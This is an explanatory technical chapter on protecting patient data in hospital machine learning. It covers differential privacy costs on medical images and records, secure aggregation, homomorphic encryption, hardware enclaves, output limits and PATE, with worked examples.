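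NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor that promises nobody can be re-identified because its software uses differential privacy. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's guidance for judging such promises. To judge one, a hospital needs to know at least the total ε, the value of δ, whose data the guarantee covers, and whether it protects each record or each patient's full set of records.

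### The accuracy cost on medical images

The largest recent comparison is by Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*. They used 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets to train models to detect five conditions. Each model had 49.5 million weights. The models started from different initial weights, four sets of which came from earlier training on other images. The table gives average AUCs.

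| Starting point | No privacy | ε up to 9 | ε up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on other chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.830 | 0.821 |
| The same, but with private training | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.772 |
| Trained on everyday photographs without labels | 0.857 | 0.754 | 0.732 |
| Trained on everyday photographs with labels | 0.846 | 0.726 | 0.668 |
| Random weights | 0.639 | 0.529 | 0.521 |

Without privacy protection, the four pretrained models reached similar accuracy. With ε up to 1, a model pretrained on chest X-rays lost 0.05 in accuracy, while one pretrained on labelled photographs lost 0.18. A model pretrained on images closer to the task has less to learn from the noisy gradients. For the best pretrained model, relaxing ε from 1 to 9 recovered only 0.009, so a hospital using that model has little reason to choose the weaker privacy guarantee.

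However, the best starting point came from 153,255 X-rays of other patients, whom the guarantee did not cover. Protecting them too, with an ε of about 8, lowered performance by roughly another 0.05. The guarantees applied to each X-ray rather than each patient, so patients with several X-rays had weaker protection.

Performance fell most on small datasets. On the smallest, which had 12,000 training images, the score of the model first trained on labelled photographs fell from 0.885 to 0.594 at the strictest setting, while the score of the one first trained on chest X-rays fell from 0.943 to 0.905. Hospital B has only 1,000 patients, so it could expect a larger drop from the same training.

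B could reduce the loss by training fewer weights. In *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, the hospital keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested LoRA with the best starting point on two datasets, where it roughly halved the loss at the strictest setting.

#### Small groups of patients

Private training can reduce accuracy more for small groups. An unusual patient often has a large gradient because the model predicts that patient badly, so clipping removes more of it. With fewer similar patients, their combined gradients are also less likely to exceed the noise. *Private, fair and accurate* (2023) warned that differential privacy could therefore worsen existing differences in accuracy between groups.

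Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared accuracy between men and women and across three age groups. It was usually lowest for patients aged 70 and over. With the best starting point, the strictest privacy setting widened the average AUC gap between the best and worst age groups from 0.039 to 0.044. The AUC for the group with the lowest AUC overall fell by 0.059, to 0.782.

The gap between groups can narrow because the model has become worse for all of them. For the model first trained on labelled photographs, the age gap narrowed slightly with privacy protection, from 0.066 to 0.062, but the worst group's AUC fell by 0.177. A hospital should check the accuracy for each group as well as the difference between groups.

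Chest X-rays may also be easier than other health data to protect with differential privacy. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review, found larger losses of accuracy for tissue slides, skin images and recordings of disordered speech, largely because the datasets were smaller or more varied. At an ε of about 1, training often failed or accuracy dropped sharply. The review also found that few studies had examined fairness.

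### The accuracy cost on health records

Results on health records vary even more. Tertulino predicted deaths in hospital from 466,351 admissions in MIMIC-IV, divided among five care units that stood in for separate hospitals. Each unit trained privately with σ = 1.5 and C = 1. The AUC fell only from 0.898 to 0.896, but other measures got worse.

| Measure | Without privacy | With private training |
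|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.898 | 0.896 |
| Share of deaths flagged in advance | 44% | 67% |
| Share of flagged patients who died | 22% | 14% |
| F1 score, which combines the two shares above | 0.295 | 0.230 |
| Training time | 486 seconds | 2,012 seconds |

About 2% of patients died. Per 10,000 admissions, the original model would flag roughly 400 patients, of whom 88 would die. The private model would flag about 960, of whom 133 would die. The hospital could also have flagged more of the patients who died by lowering the original model's cut-off, if it considered the extra false alarms worthwhile. Averaged over different cut-offs, the share of flagged patients who died fell from 0.255 to 0.215, so the private model was worse overall.

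Training took four times as long because the computer had to calculate and clip each patient's gradient separately. Aroua and colleagues note that simple implementations for language models can also need a prohibitive amount of memory to store all these gradients.

The same noise gave the units different privacy guarantees. ε was 1.19 for the largest unit and 9.12 for the one with the least training data. Each record in a larger dataset appears in a smaller fraction of the batches, so each training step uses less of the privacy budget. Hospital B would generally need more noise than hospital A to give its patients the same protection, even though it has fewer patients to average the noise over.

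These figures probably overstate the protection for patients who died. Deaths were rare, so Tertulino added artificial records made by blending the records of similar patients. One real patient could influence several artificial records, but the privacy calculation counted each record as a separate person.

Private training has reduced performance much more on other tasks. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) tested models that assign diagnosis codes to clinical text. The best F1 score fell from 0.52 without privacy to about 0.26 at ε = 2. Training a small model to imitate a larger one kept 63% of the original score at ε = 6. In *Embedding-Space Data Augmentation to Prevent Membership Inference Attacks in Clinical Time Series* (2025), private training with the least noise tested made a membership attack no better than guessing, but raised the average squared error of forecasts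 by 47% on two collections of hospital records.

### Does a large epsilon still help?

In theory, an ε of 8 puts almost no limit on membership inference, but in practice attacks often fail against models trained with that budget. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) ran four query-only attacks on differentially private classifiers of everyday images, and at budgets up to ε = 8 the attacks had AUCs close to 0.5 (chance level). *DIME* (2026) reports similar results for image generators trained on 1,000 photographs of faces, with ε = 1, 4 and 10.

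The difference arises partly because the formal limit assumes the patient most exposed to attack and an attacker who knows everything else. Real attackers know less, and most patients are less exposed. But average results can miss a few exposed patients, as they did in the medical tests without differential privacy. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* cautions that stronger attacks, or attackers who have the model's weights, might do better.

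A large ε also gives more protection against reconstruction than against membership inference. If a patient's record could be any of a million equally plausible ones, an attacker without the model has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it. With ε = 8, the model can raise that chance by a factor of at most 2,981, to about 0.3% (plus δ). The attacker might still be able to tell whether a record they already hold was in the training data.

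Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, found that even with very large privacy budgets, differential privacy could make reconstruction impossible with a negligible loss of accuracy. They concluded that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent. The ECG results at ε = 1,000 partly support this. A patient's old records had almost no effect on the model's predictions for new ones, but on the smaller collection the ECG researchers still detected memorisation in as many as 74,070 old records.

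With too little noise, the formal guarantee becomes meaningless. *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes training with so little noise that ε was between 3 million and 115 million. That noise might still hinder a particular attack, but the hospital would have to show this by testing. A hospital that can't add enough noise for a small ε should probably still add some, as long as it doesn't present the resulting ε as proof that its patients are safe.

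### Secure aggregation

In *secure aggregation*, the sites hide their updates with random numbers that cancel when the server adds the updates together. *Optimal Communication and Key Rate Region for Hierarchical Secure Aggregation* (2024) describes a common method in which every pair of sites agrees on a secret random number, called a *mask*. One site adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own.

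Suppose three equally large hospitals, A, B and C, want to average their creatinine weights. A and B share a mask of 7.31, A and C share 2.10, and B and C share 4.60.

| Hospital | Weight | Masks | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | +7.31 + 2.10 | 10.21 |
| B | 0.25 | −7.31 + 4.60 | −2.46 |
| C | 0.50 | −2.10 − 4.60 | −6.20 |
| Sum | 1.55 | 0 | 1.55 |

The server can compute the sum, 1.55, and the average, 0.52, but not what any hospital contributed. Real systems use much larger random numbers, so the server can't work out anything about a hospital's weight from the masked value alone. If the hospitals differ in size, each multiplies its weight by its number of patients before adding the masks.

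If a site loses its connection after the others have added their masks, the masks no longer cancel. The sites can prepare for this with *secret sharing*, in which each site splits the key to its masks into pieces and gives one to every other site. Enough pieces together can recover the key. Secret sharing makes the system more complicated, and *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) notes that communication grows with the number of sites. This growth matters more for thousands of phones than for ten hospitals.

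Unlike the noise in differential privacy, the masks used in secure aggregation cancel exactly, so they do not reduce accuracy. Gorkhali and Shrestha (2026), in *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare*, recommend secure aggregation as the most practical starting point for hospitals. They rate its effect on accuracy as low and its operational complexity as medium.

#### What secure aggregation leaves exposed

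Secure aggregation does not protect the finished model. The weights are the same as they would be without it, so membership inference and tests for memorised text work equally well.

It also hides nothing between two hospitals. In the earlier example, where the shared creatinine weight was 0.75, B can subtract its own contribution and recover A's weight:

(11,000 × 0.75 − 1,000 × 0.25) / 10,000 = 0.80

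The same happens in a larger federation if all the other sites work together against A. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025) therefore requires at least two sites that do not share their secrets with the server. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026) describes how, in some more complex designs, a server and only some of the other sites could expose parts of an honest site's update.

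The sum itself can reveal a single hospital's contribution. If only one hospital has patients with a rare condition, its gradient may be the only one with a non-zero entry for that condition, and the summed entry is then that hospital's own. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes revealing a summed entry only if enough honest sites contributed to it.

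Secure aggregation also protects each round separately. If C misses one round, the server can compare that round's sum with the previous one and estimate C's contribution, especially late in training when the updates change little. Secure aggregation makes faulty data harder to find, because the server can't check each hospital's update for anything unusual.

### Homomorphic encryption and secret shares

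*Homomorphic encryption* lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer. *Technical insights and legal considerations for advancing federated learning in bioinformatics* (Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues, 2025) describes two types. Fully homomorphic encryption allows any calculation but needs considerable computing power. Partially homomorphic encryption is much more practical, but it allows only some operations, such as addition.

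Federated averaging needs only addition, so the server can add the hospitals' encrypted updates without being able to read them. The hospitals then decrypt the total. This method has much the same limits as secure aggregation. Hospitals that all hold the same key could also decrypt each other's updates if the server passed them on.

Encryption can also protect the patients whose data B submits to A's query service. Because the readmission model's z is a weighted sum, A can calculate it from encrypted inputs using only addition and multiplication by its own weights. B then decrypts z and turns it into a probability, and A never sees the patient's age, creatinine or earlier stays. Encrypting the queries does not protect A's patients, though. B gets the exact value of z, so four queries are still enough to copy the model.

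A large neural network generally needs fully homomorphic encryption because its operations are more complicated. Gorkhali and Shrestha rate the complexity of homomorphic encryption as very high, though its effect on accuracy is low.

*Secure multiparty computation* avoids this kind of encryption by having each hospital split its numbers into random shares and give one to each partner. For example, hospital A could split 0.80 into 5.13, −2.90 and −1.43. The partners calculate with their shares and combine only the results. The answer is exact, but Malpetti and colleagues note that the method takes a lot of computation and messages between hospitals, and gets harder as more join.

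Another design uses two servers. One receives noisy updates, and the other receives only the noise and adds it up so that the first can subtract the total. This needs much less computation, but the protection fails if the two servers share what they hold.

### Hardware enclaves

The hardware enclave described earlier, which could protect a transferred model on B's computer, could also run the server in federated learning. The updates would be readable only inside the enclave, so the company operating the machine could not inspect them. The server program could still check each update for faults, which it could not do under ordinary secure aggregation. Hospitals could also send encrypted records to an enclave and train on the pooled data there, but the records would then leave their sites.

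Before sending anything, the hospitals need to know what program is running. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain that trusted hardware can issue a certificate showing that a result came from a particular program and input. The certificate doesn't show that the program is safe or the data correct. If the agreed program releases a model that has memorised patient data, the hardware will still run it as written.

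For large language models, enclaves are more practical than calculating on encrypted data, because the processor works on unencrypted data inside protected memory. Aroua and colleagues describe using enclaves to run medical models in the cloud without exposing patients' details to the cloud company's staff. The hospital has to use suitable processors and trust their manufacturer, and side-channel attacks may still reveal what the enclave is meant to hide.

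### Limits on queries and output

A hospital that runs a query service can limit the number of queries or give less detailed answers. Neither works for a weights file.

Rounding a model's predicted probabilities helps very little against membership inference. In the earlier example, the model's z for a 44-year-old was 1.1, a result about 160 times more likely if the patient was in the training data. That z corresponds to a predicted probability of 75.03%. Rounding the probability to 75% barely changes z, so the attacker loses almost no information.

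Returning only "high risk" for probabilities above 50% helps more. In the same example, a model trained on the patient's record would give that answer 98% of the time, and a model trained without it 16% of the time. The answer is therefore about six times as likely if the record was in the training data, which is much weaker evidence than before but still useful to an attacker.

An attacker can also learn more from labels by altering the record slightly and querying again until the label changes, which shows how far the record is from the boundary between high and low risk. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) cites several attacks that need only labels. Limiting queries makes this harder, though an attacker could use several accounts.

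Less detailed answers are also less useful clinically. If B receives only labels, it cannot recalibrate the risks for its own patients or tell an 85% risk from a 55% one.

### Noisy voting among models

PATE, short for *private aggregation of teacher ensembles*, produces a model that a hospital can give away with a formal guarantee. Aroua and colleagues describe it as an alternative to DP-SGD. Hospital A could use it as follows:

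1. A divides its 10,000 patients into 100 groups and trains a separate model, called a *teacher*, on each group.
2. A takes a set of public records without outcomes and has every teacher label each one, for example as above or below a 20% risk of readmission.
3. A counts the votes, adds random noise to each count and keeps only the label with the higher noisy count.
4. A trains a new model, the *student*, on the public records and their noisy labels.
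5. A sends the student to B and keeps the teachers.

Each patient is in only one group, so removing a patient can change at most one teacher's vote. If that changes a 90–10 vote to 89–11, the noise easily hides the difference. With Laplace noise, a common type, at a scale of 20, each label has an ε of 0.1. This noise would reverse a 90–10 vote about 3% of the time and a 55–45 vote about 38% of the time, so the student gets reliable labels only when a large majority of teachers agree.

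Labelling 200 public records would give a total ε of 20 by simple addition. More refined accounting adds less to ε for records on which nearly all the teachers agree. Training the student on these labels doesn't increase ε, because it uses no further information about A's patients. B can have all the student's weights and query it as often as it likes without weakening the guarantee.

PATE works with any kind of model, including decision trees, because it does not require gradient clipping. But each of A's teachers would learn from only 100 patients, and B could not use the method well with 1,000 patients. A would also need suitable public records to label. If B supplied its own patients' records instead, A would see them, as it would with a query service.

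Several hospitals could instead each train one teacher, which resembles the label sharing in FedCT with noise added to the votes. This would even protect a whole hospital, because each has only one vote. But with 20 hospitals, noise at a scale of 20 would reverse even a unanimous vote about 28% of the time. Reducing the scale to 4 would cut this to about 1%, but each label would then add 0.5 to ε, and 200 labels would bring the total to 100. Hospital-level protection through voting therefore needs far more hospitals than most medical federations have.
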